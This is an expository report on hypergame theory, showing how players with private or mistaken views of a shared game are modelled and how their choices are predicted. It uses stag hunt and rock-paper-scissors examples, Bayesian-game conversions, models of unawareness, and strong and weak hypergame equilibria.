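# When agents play different games: private and mistaken views of a shared interaction

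## How players can share a situation and be in different games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its standard models, all the players are in the same game and understand it in the same way.

People who deal with one another often don't share the same view of their situation. A bidder may not know that a rival exists, and a driver may mistakenly believe that a pedestrian has seen the car. Each of them can reason well and still reach a result that nobody wanted, because they reasoned about different games. Since the late 1970s, hypergame theory has modeled such cases by collecting each participant's version of the game in a single model, called a hypergame. Other researchers use the terms perceived, subjective or conjectured games for much the same idea.

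### The parts of a game

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) lists four parts of a game: players, actions, payoffs and information. Players make the decisions, and actions are the choices open to each of them. One action from every player makes an outcome. Payoffs are numbers that express how much each player values each outcome, though hypergame analysts often use a ranking instead because exact numbers are hard to justify. Information is what a player knows when choosing, such as what the others have already done and what they want.

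A small game called the stag hunt has all of these. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces it to Rousseau, who imagined men posted to catch a deer and remarked that any of them would run off after a passing hare. Skyrms points out that Rousseau did not say how much a hare or a share of the deer was worth, so anyone analysing the hunt has to supply the numbers. Suppose two hunters, A and B, choose between stag and hare at the same moment, without talking. It takes two people to catch a stag but only one to catch a hare, and two hare hunters get in each other's way. A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

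| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hunts stag | 6, 6 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is an action that does at least as well for a player as any other, given what the others do. If B hunts stag, A's best response is stag, since 6 beats 3. If B hunts hare, A does better with hare, since 2 beats 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest. This game has two in which the hunters choose outright: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. (In a third, each hunter picks stag at random with probability 0.4.)

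If A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 6*p* to A on average and hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so stag is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.4. Game theorists also compare equilibria by two criteria, which *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) defines. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives both players a higher payoff, and risk-dominant if its action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. The criteria often conflict, but here the stag equilibrium meets both. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, stag earns 3 on average and hare earns 2.5, so A has good reason to hunt stag.

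### What the usual analysis takes for granted

A's reasoning depends not only on the table but also on B having the same table, reasoning sensibly from it, and expecting A to do the same. Game theorists ensure this by assuming common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how this differs from a fact that everyone merely knows. Each student in a class may know that the instructor will be late but think that nobody else does. Once one student announces it aloud, they all know that they all know.

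Much of game theory's power to predict depends on the assumption that players recognise the game they are in. According to *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a standard analysis requires players to be rational, to recognise the structure of the game, and to hold correct beliefs about each other's rationality and preferences. Devetag and Warglien (2008), in *Playing the wrong game*, observe that theorists generally assume the structure is well understood and common knowledge, and that only some have challenged this.

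Standard theory allows for ignorance through Bayesian games, in which a player may not know what another player wants and assigns probabilities to the possibilities. The players normally still share a list of possibilities and a set of starting probabilities, known as a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because their information does. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities for the same event if those probabilities are common knowledge between them. So if people openly and persistently disagree about what is going on, either the common prior or some of the common knowledge is missing. A common prior also doesn't help players whose shared list omits the true possibility.

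### True, private and intended games

This report distinguishes three versions of an interaction. The true game consists of the players, actions and payoffs that actually govern the interaction, as an informed outside observer would describe them. A private game is the version that one player bases their choices on. The intended game is the one that the designer of the rules, experiment or system meant participants to play. An interaction without a designer, such as two people hunting in a forest, has no intended game, unlike a stag hunt that two students play on a laboratory computer.

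These names let us ask how far a player's view is from the truth, from another player's view, and from what the designer intended. The three answers can differ. If both hunters make the same mistake about the price of hares, their views agree but are both wrong. Or a programming error might make the laboratory software pay 7 to a lone hare hunter when the experimenter meant to pay 3. A student who has worked out the 7 from earlier rounds is then right about the true game but wrong about the intended one, and the reverse holds for a student who trusts the printed instructions.

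Comparing two tables cell by cell gives little idea of how much damage a difference will do. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) measure the damage directly in *Game-to-Real Gap*. Each player writes down a conjectured game, solves it for what everyone will do, and then carries out only its own part of the solution. The game-to-real gap is the cost the player actually bears minus the cost it predicted. They study games on networks, in which a player's cost depends on its own action, an outside shock and weighted links to the other players. For any disagreement between the players' models, however small, and any loss, however large, they construct a game in which every player's gap exceeds that loss. This is a worst case, and the most exposed networks are those in which effects travel round almost undiminished, such as a ring with link weights close to one. Still, it means there is no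 general guarantee that players with nearly matching views will get nearly the result they predicted.

### Missing facts and reduced models

Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, lists information asymmetry and bounded rationality among the reasons players form private views. Information asymmetry means that a player lacks facts that others have, while bounded rationality leads a player who has the facts to build a wrong or reduced model from them.

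Players can be in different games because one of them is missing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pedestrian who causes a small traffic jam by crossing against a red light. She had not noticed the signal, but all the motorists knew it was red. Her reasoning was sound, since walking would have been sensible on a green light.

Haggling is an everyday example of people using a reduced model. Devetag and Warglien cite repeated findings, in laboratories and in real negotiations, that bargainers miss agreements that would benefit both sides because they assume a fixed pie, in which one party's gain must be the other's loss. A landlord and a tenant, for example, might fight over the monthly rent even though the landlord hates empty months, the tenant hates moving, and each has heard the other say so. A longer lease at a slightly lower rent would suit them both.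 They have all the facts they need to see this, but they have reduced the situation to a contest over the rent.

The idea that people choose within a reduced model goes back to Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* separated the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set the person considers, and suggested that people may deliberately simplify their model of a situation until they can compute with it. Simon tested this on chess, where sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines that needed examining to fewer than 100 in each of two positions. In 1990 David Kreps wrote of economic choice in general that the model someone acts on is typically simplified, misspecified, or both. Simplifying is not a failing in itself, since nobody could play chess without it, but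 it does harm when the model leaves out something that matters.

The line between the two causes is not sharp. Simon remarked that a person's state of information can be counted as a feature of the person just as well as of the surroundings. The red light was in plain view, and the pedestrian may have missed it because she was watching the cars. A practical way to tell the causes apart is to supply the fact and see whether the person acts differently. Calling out "it's red" will probably stop the pedestrian. Telling the landlord again that the tenant hates moving may change nothing, because he already knew that and had left it out of his view of the bargain.

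### The misread stag hunt

Now suppose B misreads the hunters' table and believes that if only one player hunts hare, that player gets 7 instead of 3.

| A's choice, B's choice | True game | B's private game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag, stag | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 7 |
| Hare, stag | 3, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Hare, hare | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In B's version, hunting hare is better whatever A does (7 rather than 6 if A hunts stag, and 2 rather than 0 if A hunts hare), so game theorists would call it a dominant action. B's private game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (here, hunt stag) or defect (hunt hare). A player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Trencsenyi uses the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0 for these outcomes, while B sees 7, 6, 2 and 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to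 defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting, whereas in a stag hunt that certainty makes cooperating the best choice.

A sees the true table, assumes that B sees it too, and hunts stag. B hunts hare. A gets 0 and B gets 3, when they could have had 6 each by both hunting stag. Their joint total of 3 is the lowest in the true table. If A had made B's mistake as well, both would have hunted hare and got 2 each, so in this game an error by one hunter lowers the total more than the same error by both. A had expected 6, and B had expected 2 because B thought A would hunt hare too. B therefore got more than expected, but less than the 7 that B's own table gives for this outcome. That discrepancy may or may not lead B to correct the table.

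Neither hunter reasoned badly within the game they saw. In Devetag and Warglien's experiments, subjects who misrepresented a game also went on to act consistently with their mistaken version. B's mistake is less typical, because most of the wrong versions in those experiments were simpler than the real game, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has the most complex preferences of the four kinds of game that Devetag and Warglien compare. The landlord's belief in a fixed pie is closer to the usual error. The theory in *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) also assumes that players act on the game they perceive, by choosing its Nash equilibrium. The paper notes that a game with identical payoffs for both players can look different to each of them.

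Whether B's misreading changes the kind of game depends on its size. If B had taken the lone hare payoff to be 5, the private game would still be a stag hunt, but B would need to be more than two-thirds sure that A would choose stag before doing the same, against 40 per cent in the true game. At 6, B would have no reason to choose stag. Physical circumstances can change a game just as easily. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowing boat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each wants to row regardless of what the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. Someone on the shore who could not make out the oars would have trouble telling which game they were in.

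B can also make the same choice for another reason. Suppose B reads their own payoffs correctly but believes that A would get 7 for hunting hare alone. B then expects A to hunt hare, and does the same only to avoid hunting stag alone. If A holds the matching belief about B, both hunt hare, although each would have hunted stag with a partner they trusted to do the same.

The psychologist Scott Plous argued that the nuclear arms race had become what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which both superpowers preferred mutual reductions to everything else, dreaded disarming alone, and believed that the other side would most like to be the only one armed. Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, added members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated what the leaders on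 each side wanted. Answers from stand-ins and third parties are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders preferred, and senators have obvious reasons to say they favor disarmament. Plous also acknowledged that the preferences had resembled a true prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War.

Writers on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work, disagree about which of the same two games describes a race between states to build it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival keeps racing loses security. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race would threaten even the winner with war and loss of control, which makes the situation a trust dilemma, another name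 for the stag hunt. Their payoff table is easy to misread because it matches their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the table gives a lone cooperator 2 and a lone defector 0, which makes restraint the dominant strategy.

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a race is the only stable outcome when states put a low cost on losing control of an AI system. At higher costs the situation can become a trust dilemma, and when the cost is high enough both states pause voluntarily. Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the cost they perceive. Their model gives both states the same cost, but two governments could easily perceive different ones, and one might then see a trust dilemma where the other saw a race it had to win.

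## Writing down the true game and each player's version of it

A single payoff table can't represent how two governments see a game if they perceive different payoffs. In 1977 Peter Bennett founded hypergame theory by proposing that each participant should have their own table. In *Hypergame Theory*, Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015) write that a player in such a model may be wrong about what the other players want, what they can do, whether some of them are in the game, or any combination of these.

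The analyst first writes down the true game's players, actions and payoffs. This record is needed to tell which players are mistaken, because a mismatch between two players' versions shows only that at least one is wrong. Then, for each player, the analyst lists who the player thinks is involved, what they think each participant can do, and how they think each participant ranks the outcomes. Finally, the analyst decides how far to model what the players believe about one another's lists.

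### One list for each player

Trencsenyi and colleagues write a hypergame as *H* = (*N*, {*G*ᵢ}), where *N* is the set of actual players and *G*ᵢ = (*N*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ) is the private game of player *i*. *N*ᵢ contains the players whom *i* perceives. *A*ᵢ contains the combinations of actions that *i* thinks possible, built from the lists *A*ᵢⱼ of what *i* thinks each player *j* can do. *R*ᵢ contains the rankings *R*ᵢⱼ that *i* attributes to each player *j*. Matching subscripts, as in *A*₁₁, stand for a player's view of themselves.

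Their example is rock-paper-scissors with a player who doesn't know that scissors exists. The version below corrects a few slips in the printed one.

| | True game | Player 1's private game | Player 2's private game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Player 1's actions | rock, paper, scissors | rock, paper, scissors | rock, paper |
| Player 2's actions | rock, paper, scissors | rock, paper, scissors | rock, paper |
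| Each player's ranking | win, tie, loss | win, tie, loss | win, tie, loss |

Nothing beats paper in player 2's game, so player 2 always shows paper. Player 1 sees the ordinary game, whose only Nash equilibrium is for each player to show each gesture a third of the time. In about a third of the rounds, player 1 shows scissors, which produces an outcome missing from player 2's table. Hypergame theorists call this strategic surprise, and Bennett and a colleague used a similar omission to explain the fall of France in 1940.

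The effect of a missing action depends on which lists it is missing from. Suppose player 2 knows about scissors but has hurt a hand and can't make the gesture, and both players know this. Scissors is now missing only from player 2's actions, and player 2 still has to guard against player 1's scissors. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, in equilibrium player 2 shows rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, while player 1 shows paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. Player 1 gains a third of a point per round on average. If player 2 had instead never heard of scissors, and player 1 knew this, player 1 would gain a full point every round.

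A player's version of the game can also leave out another player. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) starts from Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium enrichment equipment while feeding false data to its control system. In the paper's model, a defender tries to run a plant as cheaply as possible within its operating limits, and an attacker falsifies the figures that the defender relies on. An unsuspecting defender lists only itself as a player, so it treats the task as an engineering problem. The attacker could do harm without altering the plant itself, and falsifying the limits could hurt the defender more than falsifying the costs.

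The notation requires *N*ᵢ to be a subset of *N*, so it can't represent the opposite error, believing in a player who isn't there. To model an imaginary rival, such as a competitor that a bidder wrongly believes is in the auction, an analyst can add the rival to *N* and make "stay out" its only action in the true game.

### Ranks or numbers, and which parts may differ

Hypergame analysts usually prefer rankings to numbers. Rankings are enough to find best responses when everyone makes an outright choice, but they lose information when a player has to weigh probabilities. In the stag hunt of the previous section, suppose one hunter correctly thinks that hunting hare alone has a payoff of 3, and another thinks it has a payoff of 5. Both rank the four outcomes in the same order, so a hypergame built on rankings would treat them as having the same view. Yet the second hunter needs to be much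 surer that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same. Numbers are worth using when players randomise, or when they are unsure what the others will do and their best choice depends on how likely each action is.

The analyst also has to decide which parts of the game may vary between players. Often only the payoffs need to vary, as with B's misread table. Bakker and colleagues mention a subtler difference, in which some players distinguish between actions that others regard as identical. The method in *General hypergame analysis within the graph model for conflict resolution* (2018) also allows decision-makers to misperceive themselves. A small example from Kovach and colleagues raises this possibility. Row's table has two actions for each player and Column's has three, so Column thinks Row has an action that Row doesn't know about. Either Column has imagined it or Row has overlooked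 one of their own options, and the two tables don't show which.

Each part that can vary makes the model easier to fit to any behaviour, so it is safer to start with every private game equal to the true one and change an entry only when evidence supports it.

### Beliefs about other players' games

Wang, Hipel and Fraser arranged hypergames into levels in 1988. At level 0 all the players share one game, written as (*N*, *P*, *S*, *U*, *V*), where *N* is the set of players, *P* the options each player has, *S* the options each player considers, *U* the outcomes and *V* the preferences. Separating *P* from *S* allows for players who overlook an option they have, as player 2 overlooks scissors. At level 1 the private games differ, but each player assumes that everyone shares their own game. At level 2 at least one player realises that views may differ and has a picture of the others' games.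 At level 3 a player also has a picture of what the others believe about everyone's games.

To distinguish level 1 from level 2, Bakker and colleagues write *p*(A, *G*) for A's perception of the game and *p*(AB, *G*) for A's perception of B's perception of it. At level 1 the two players see different games, but each assumes that the other sees what they see, so *p*(AB, *G*) = *p*(A, *G*) and *p*(BA, *G*) = *p*(B, *G*). At level 2 at least one of these equations fails.

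If player 1 finds out that player 2 has never heard of scissors, the rock-paper-scissors example moves to level 2. Player 1 can now predict that player 2 will show paper, and respond with scissors. A third layer would add player 1's idea of what player 2 thinks player 1 sees. That game also has only rock and paper, since player 2 can't think anyone else sees a gesture that player 2 has never conceived of. The analyst can leave out the third layer because it doesn't change either player's choice.

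To connect the layers, Wang, Hipel and Fraser use perception functions. The function *f*ᵢ takes some part of player *j*'s game, such as a list of actions, and returns player *i*'s picture of it. Applying one function after another gives a picture of a picture. The errors come in three kinds:

- An omitted element is in the original but not in the picture, like scissors for player 2.
- An invented element is in the picture but not in the original. A player who expects a fourth gesture has invented one.
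- A distorted picture has the right elements but gets something else about them wrong. A player who thinks that rock beats paper knows every gesture and has the wrong ranking.

An accurate picture of another player's game includes that player's mistakes. If player 2's game wrongly leaves out scissors and player 1 correctly sees this, player 1's picture of player 2's game should also leave out scissors, and that omission is not an error by player 1.

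The order of subscripts varies between papers. For Bakker and colleagues, AB means A's perception of B's perception. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) puts the perceiver last, so viewpoint *ji* is *j*'s view as *i* perceives it. Copying a model from one notation into the other without reversing the letters assigns each player's beliefs to the wrong player.

The number of games to write down grows with the number of players. Two players need only two more games for each layer. Five players need 5 games for their own views, 20 for their views of one another's views, and 80 for the next layer. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3, partly to keep the model tractable and partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason more than three steps deep. Level 3 is a sensible maximum, but it is a poor default because many situations need fewer layers,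 and a layer is worth including only if it changes what some player does.

Every finite stack of layers also ends with the analyst's assumption that everyone in the deepest view shares that view. Sasaki and Kijima use the term "inside common knowledge" for the corresponding state of mind, in which a player believes that their own game is common knowledge, whether or not it is. The analyst needs no further layers to describe such a player's view.

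### Harsanyi's alternative: probabilities over types

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, had already argued that the endless regress of such beliefs was the main reason for the slow progress of another approach, the theory of incomplete information. If two firms don't know each other's costs, the first firm's price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it expects the second firm to expect about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

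Harsanyi represented everything private about a player with a single variable, called the player's type. A firm's type includes its costs, its financial resources and what it knows or believes about its rival. At the start of the game, the players' types are drawn at random from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player learns only their own type. This turns a game with partly unknown rules into a game with known rules and a hidden draw, which ordinary game theory can handle.

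Suppose each firm has either low or high costs. The probability that both have low costs is 0.4, the probability that both have high costs is also 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A low-cost firm then assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to its rival having low costs, while a high-cost firm assigns it probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The two firms can hold very different beliefs, but both derive them from the same four probabilities, and each can work out what its rival would believe at either cost level.

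That table is the common prior. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* says a Bayesian game has a common prior if every type's beliefs can be derived from one probability distribution by conditioning on that type. Harsanyi assumed this for most of his paper and later extended the theory to players whose beliefs can't all be derived from one distribution. He credited Reinhard Selten with a version that works with or without a common prior. In Selten's version, every possible type is a separate player who chooses a strategy, and a lottery then decides which of them take part.

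In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, Mertens and Zamir later showed that a Bayesian game can represent the endless hierarchies, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game. The regress can therefore be handled mathematically, though the finite game may still be large.

Most later work has kept the common prior. Without it, even a game with finitely many actions may have no Bayesian equilibrium. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) cites such a game, constructed by Friedenberg and Meier, which has no equilibrium when the set of types is large enough to include every possible hierarchy of beliefs.

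### Can every hypergame become a Bayesian game?

It can, as Sasaki and Kijima (2012) proved in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* for hypergames in which all the players take their own view to be common knowledge. The proof builds on Harsanyi's argument that being unaware of an action is equivalent to believing that it would give whoever used it an extremely low payoff, because in both cases nobody expects the action to be used.

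The conversion first gives every version of the game the same players, adding anyone missing from a private game with a single sensible action, "non-participation". It then gives each player the same actions in every version, adding any action a private game lacks with a payoff of minus infinity for the player who uses it and an arbitrary number *c* for the others. The table below shows player 2's converted version of rock-paper-scissors, with player 1's payoff first.

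| | 2 shows rock | 2 shows paper | 2 shows scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 shows rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | *c*, −∞ |
| 1 shows paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | *c*, −∞ |
| 1 shows scissors | −∞, *c* | −∞, *c* | −∞, −∞ |

Both players showing paper is still the only equilibrium. Now that the private games differ only in their payoffs, each can become a type. Player 1 has a type that sees the ordinary game and a type that sees the table above, and so does player 2. Each type is certain that the other player is of the matching type. In reality, a player 1 who sees the ordinary game faces a player 2 who sees the table above, a pairing both consider impossible. A common prior that gives each of the two matching pairs a probability of one half fits these beliefs, but any common prior that fits them gives the actual pairing a probability of zero. Sasaki and Kijima's 2016 paper extends the conversion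 to hypergames with any number of layers.

What the conversion preserves depends on how the analyst predicts play, which the next section explains. The proofs cover only non-random choices, so they don't apply to player 1's random play in the ordinary game.

| Prediction in the hypergame | Counterpart in the Bayesian game |
| --- | --- |
| Weak hypergame equilibrium: each player's action belongs to some Nash equilibrium of their private game | Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type does its best given its own beliefs |
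| Subjective rationalisability, for layered hypergames: each action is a best response to what the player thinks the others will do, which is in turn a best response to what the player thinks they expect, and so on | Bayesian Nash equilibrium |
| Best response equilibrium: each action is best, by the player's own payoffs, against what the others actually do | Nash equilibrium computed with the actual types; some of these have no counterpart in the hypergame if a player is unaware of another player or of another's action |
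| Strong hypergame equilibrium: a Nash equilibrium in every private game | None, according to Sasaki and Kijima |

This invites the objection that hypergames are redundant. Bayesian games can express everything that hypergames can, and more. For example, a plain hypergame contains no probabilities, so it cannot represent a hunter who is 70 per cent sure that the partner sees the true table.

Sasaki and Kijima's first reply is that hypergames are simpler, and their example supports this. In a game where each player has at most four actions, the hypergame has two best response equilibria. The Bayesian version has 48, mostly because each equilibrium must also specify what types that don't exist would do. Ignoring those types' choices leaves three outcomes, and the third is an artefact in which each player uses an action the other has never conceived of. The difference is greater for layered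 hypergames, because the Bayesian version needs infinitely many types.

A second reply is that strong hypergame equilibrium has no counterpart among the existing concepts for Bayesian games, but it is easy to express in Bayesian terms, even if nobody had a name for it. If every private game contains all the players, a strong hypergame equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which each player does the same thing whatever their type.

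The strongest reply concerns unawareness. The conversion replaces a player 2 who has never heard of scissors with one who knows the gesture and believes it would be infinitely bad for anyone who used it. Both versions of player 2 make the same choice in a single round, but they can behave differently once player 1 has shown scissors.

*Preservation of Misperceptions*, which introduced the idea of a strong equilibrium under another name, reasonably holds that the right model depends on the situation. Bayesian games suit players who know the possibilities but are unsure which one is true, while hypergames suit players who are certain but wrong, or who have never thought of the possibility that matters.

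A third format, Vane's hypergame normal form, falls between the two. It has one full payoff table, representing an expert's view, plus one player's guesses about how the opponent is thinking, each with a probability. Trencsenyi and colleagues fill it in for rock-paper-scissors. Their player gives probability 0.5 to an opponent without scissors who shows rock and paper equally often, and 0.25 each to the equilibrium player and the average online player. Together these imply rock 41 per cent of the time, paper 42 and scissors 17, so the best reply is paper. But an opponent who had never heard of scissors would always show paper, because paper beats rock. Replacing the equal split with this behaviour raises the expected share of paper to 67 per cent, and the best reply becomes scissors.

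### Why unawareness is not probability zero

*Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* distinguishes games with unawareness from Harsanyi's games on the grounds that people in the former may be unable even to conceive of something. Being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability zero, because someone who gives it probability zero has considered it and ruled it out, while an unaware person has never thought of it and so has no opinion about it.

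The difference affects how player 2 acts and how they respond to a surprise. Suppose player 2 knows about scissors but is certain that player 1 will never use it. Player 2 can still show scissors, and should if they expect rock less than a third of the time, whereas a player 2 who is unaware of scissors can't show it. If player 1 does show scissors, a player 2 in the converted game already has payoffs for it in their table, and these are terrible for whoever uses it. Someone who had never heard of the gesture has to extend their table and may well conclude that scissors is a good move. Sasaki and Kijima describe this reaction as "I didn't think of that!" They add that a hypergame alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. If an action is missing from a player's list, the player may have dismissed it or never thought of it, and the analyst should note which.

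Economists and computer scientists have built several models of unawareness. Yossi Feinberg's model resembles a layered hypergame. It specifies a game for each chain of viewpoints, such as Ann's view of Bob's view, and doesn't allow a player who is unaware of something to think that another player is aware of it.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper represent a game that unfolds over time as a collection of trees, instead of the usual single tree. The branches of each tree are the possible moves, and some trees have less detail than others. A player at a point in one tree may believe they are in a simpler one. In their example, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different concerts. The first also knows about a Mozart concert and can mention it or keep quiet. If the first keeps quiet, the second believes the game is just a choice between the other two concerts,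 with no earlier move by anyone, so they don't wonder what the silence means.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, describe the game from the point of view of every player at every point where someone moves. They also include the modeller's description, which corresponds to the true game. They adapt Nash equilibrium to these games and prove that every such game has at least one equilibrium. They also cover awareness of unawareness, where players suspect there are moves they haven't thought of. For example, a chess player may expect a stronger opponent to find a good move without knowing what it is. In the model, this player's version of the game includes an unnamed move for the opponent and a guess at what it would lead to.

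These models take more work than a plain hypergame. The extra work is worthwhile when a player is surprised partway through and play continues, or when one player can choose whether to make another aware of something. For a single simultaneous choice, it is enough to omit from a player's list whatever that player is unaware of.

### Who may write the true game, and how a bad model shows itself

Sasaki and Kijima's hypergames contain no true game. By their definition, a player misperceives another player's actions or payoffs when her view of them differs from that player's own view. The definition therefore treats players' views of themselves as correct. This is reasonable for their preferences but much less so for the actions available to them, because players can be wrong about their own situation, as the pedestrian in the previous section was.

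Harsanyi's standard was a "properly informed observer", who has exactly the information that all the players share. Such an observer could not notice a mistake that every player makes, such as both hunters having the wrong price for hares.

To catch errors like that, whoever writes down the true game needs access to what determines the results. In a laboratory this is the program that pays the subjects, and after a road accident it is the sight lines and the speeds. A designer has authority only over the intended game, which can differ from the true one, as the faulty laboratory software showed. Participants who write down the "true" game are writing down their own private games, however well informed they are. Preferences are the hardest part to establish, because the evidence for them is mostly what people say and do. If that evidence supports two rankings, analyzing both is more honest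 than picking one.

Asking what the player in the model would do exposes some faults. In the printed version of the rock-paper-scissors example, the second player ranks ties highest and doesn't distinguish a win from a loss. That player would try to match the opponent's gesture, which is a different game. Blank cells can also indicate a fault. If the players' own lists allow an outcome that is missing from one player's table, the analyst may have omitted it deliberately to represent a surprise, or may have forgotten it. In a layered model, any action that a player thinks someone else sees among their own options must also appear in that player's own game. Sasaki and Kijima impose this condition on their layered hypergames.

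Almost any choice looks rational in some private game. Kovach and colleagues explain that analysts of past conflicts showed each side's choices to be rational by defining the game that side perceived. This proves little unless there is evidence for the private game apart from the choice it explains, such as letters, minutes or earlier decisions.

### How far working agents use these models

Hypergames began as a way for an outside analyst to understand a conflict after it was over. For agents, meaning programs or robots that act on their own, the hypergame has to be part of how they choose actions. Trencsenyi and colleagues looked for such uses by searching Google Scholar for "hypergame theory", which gave 380 results as of April 2026. They set aside 29 duplicates, 18 papers in languages other than English, 8 surveys, and 202 papers that didn't really apply the theory. Of the remaining 123,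 they dropped 74 in which only the analyst used the hypergame, which left 49.

Of the 49 papers, 22 are theoretical, with no implementation. Another 12 report experiments, and 15 describe systems that Trencsenyi and colleagues call practical, meaning deployable and tested in realistic simulations. That is not evidence of everyday use. Nine of these 15 systems use a simplified version of the theory, such as private games without the full structure of layers. Cybersecurity is the most active field, and a single network of co-authors wrote 11 of the papers. The search relied on one phrase, so it will have missed work that uses other names for the same idea.

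Poor tools may partly explain the small number. Programs for writing hypergames have existed since at least 2003, but Trencsenyi and colleagues found no general-purpose language or simulation platform built for agents. The language Trencsenyi introduced in 2025 handles two players who each choose once, and it can't yet update a player's beliefs during play.

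## Working out what each player will do

A hypergame records what each player sees, but the analyst still needs a rule for predicting choices from those views. Hypergame theorists have proposed several rules, and these can give different predictions for the same set of tables. Which one to use depends on whether the players have dealt with each other before, what they believe about one another's games, and whether any player has an option that another doesn't know about.

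### Strong and weak equilibrium

The two simplest rules start from the Nash equilibria of each private game. A strong hypergame equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every player's game. A weak one requires only that each player's action belong to some Nash equilibrium of that player's game, so the players may be thinking of different equilibria.

In the misread stag hunt, "both hunt hare" is the only strong equilibrium, because it is one of two equilibria in A's table and the only one in B's. The outcome in the story, where A hunted stag and B hunted hare, is a weak equilibrium, because stag is part of an equilibrium in A's table and hare is part of the equilibrium in B's.

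In a strong equilibrium everyone does what the others expected, so nobody has a reason to change. It suits questions about where play could settle between people who meet repeatedly. The weak form suits a first meeting, when the players can rely only on their own tables. After going hungry a few times, A would probably give up on stag, and the two hunters would reach the strong equilibrium.

Kovach and colleagues report a theorem that a weak equilibrium always exists if the game is finite and players may randomise. Each private game is an ordinary game, so it has a Nash equilibrium, and the analyst can take each player's strategy from an equilibrium of that player's own game. A strong equilibrium may not exist. When player 2 has never heard of scissors, the only equilibrium in player 2's game is for both to show paper, which is not an equilibrium in player 1's game.

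The strong form can't apply when someone takes an action that is missing from another player's game. If player 1 shows scissors against paper, player 2's table has no cell for that outcome, so there is nothing to test. Brumley (2003), in *HYPANT*, ran into this problem while writing software to analyse hypergames. The program compared outcomes across players' games, and when one player's version lacked an option, the program failed to match outcomes that were the same and usually gave a wrong result. Brumley solved this by letting each option be marked "taken", "not taken" or with a question mark, which means that the player doesn't know of the option.

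The weak form has the opposite fault of being too permissive. Suppose both hunters see the true table. A hunting stag while B hunts hare still counts as a weak equilibrium, because each action belongs to one of the two equilibria. So the weak form doesn't reduce to Nash equilibrium when the players' views agree, and a failure to coordinate is not in itself evidence that the players were in different games.

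The names are also easy to confuse. Trencsenyi and colleagues use "hypergame Nash equilibrium" for the strong form, which in a layered hypergame requires the outcome to be an equilibrium in every game that any player attributes to any other. Kovach and colleagues use "hyper Nash equilibrium" for the weak form. The theorem that an equilibrium always exists holds only for the weak form.

### Using beliefs about the other player's game

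The weak form leaves out what players believe about one another's games. Suppose A finds out about B's mistake before the hunt. A's own table is still the true one, and stag is still part of one of its equilibria, so the weak form still allows A to hunt stag. But A now knows that B will hunt hare, so A would catch nothing by hunting stag.

Analysts have usually dealt with this by picking a layer to stop at, finding a Nash equilibrium in the deepest game, and then working upwards, with each player taking a best response to the actions predicted at the layer below. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, makes two objections. First, players who meet once are not guaranteed to choose equilibrium actions. Even if the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, it follows only that the players will choose rationalisable actions. These are the actions left after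 removing every action that is not a best response to anything the others might do, and repeating this with the remaining actions until no more can be removed. Second, any stopping point is arbitrary, because what a player does at the deepest layer depends on the layer beneath it.

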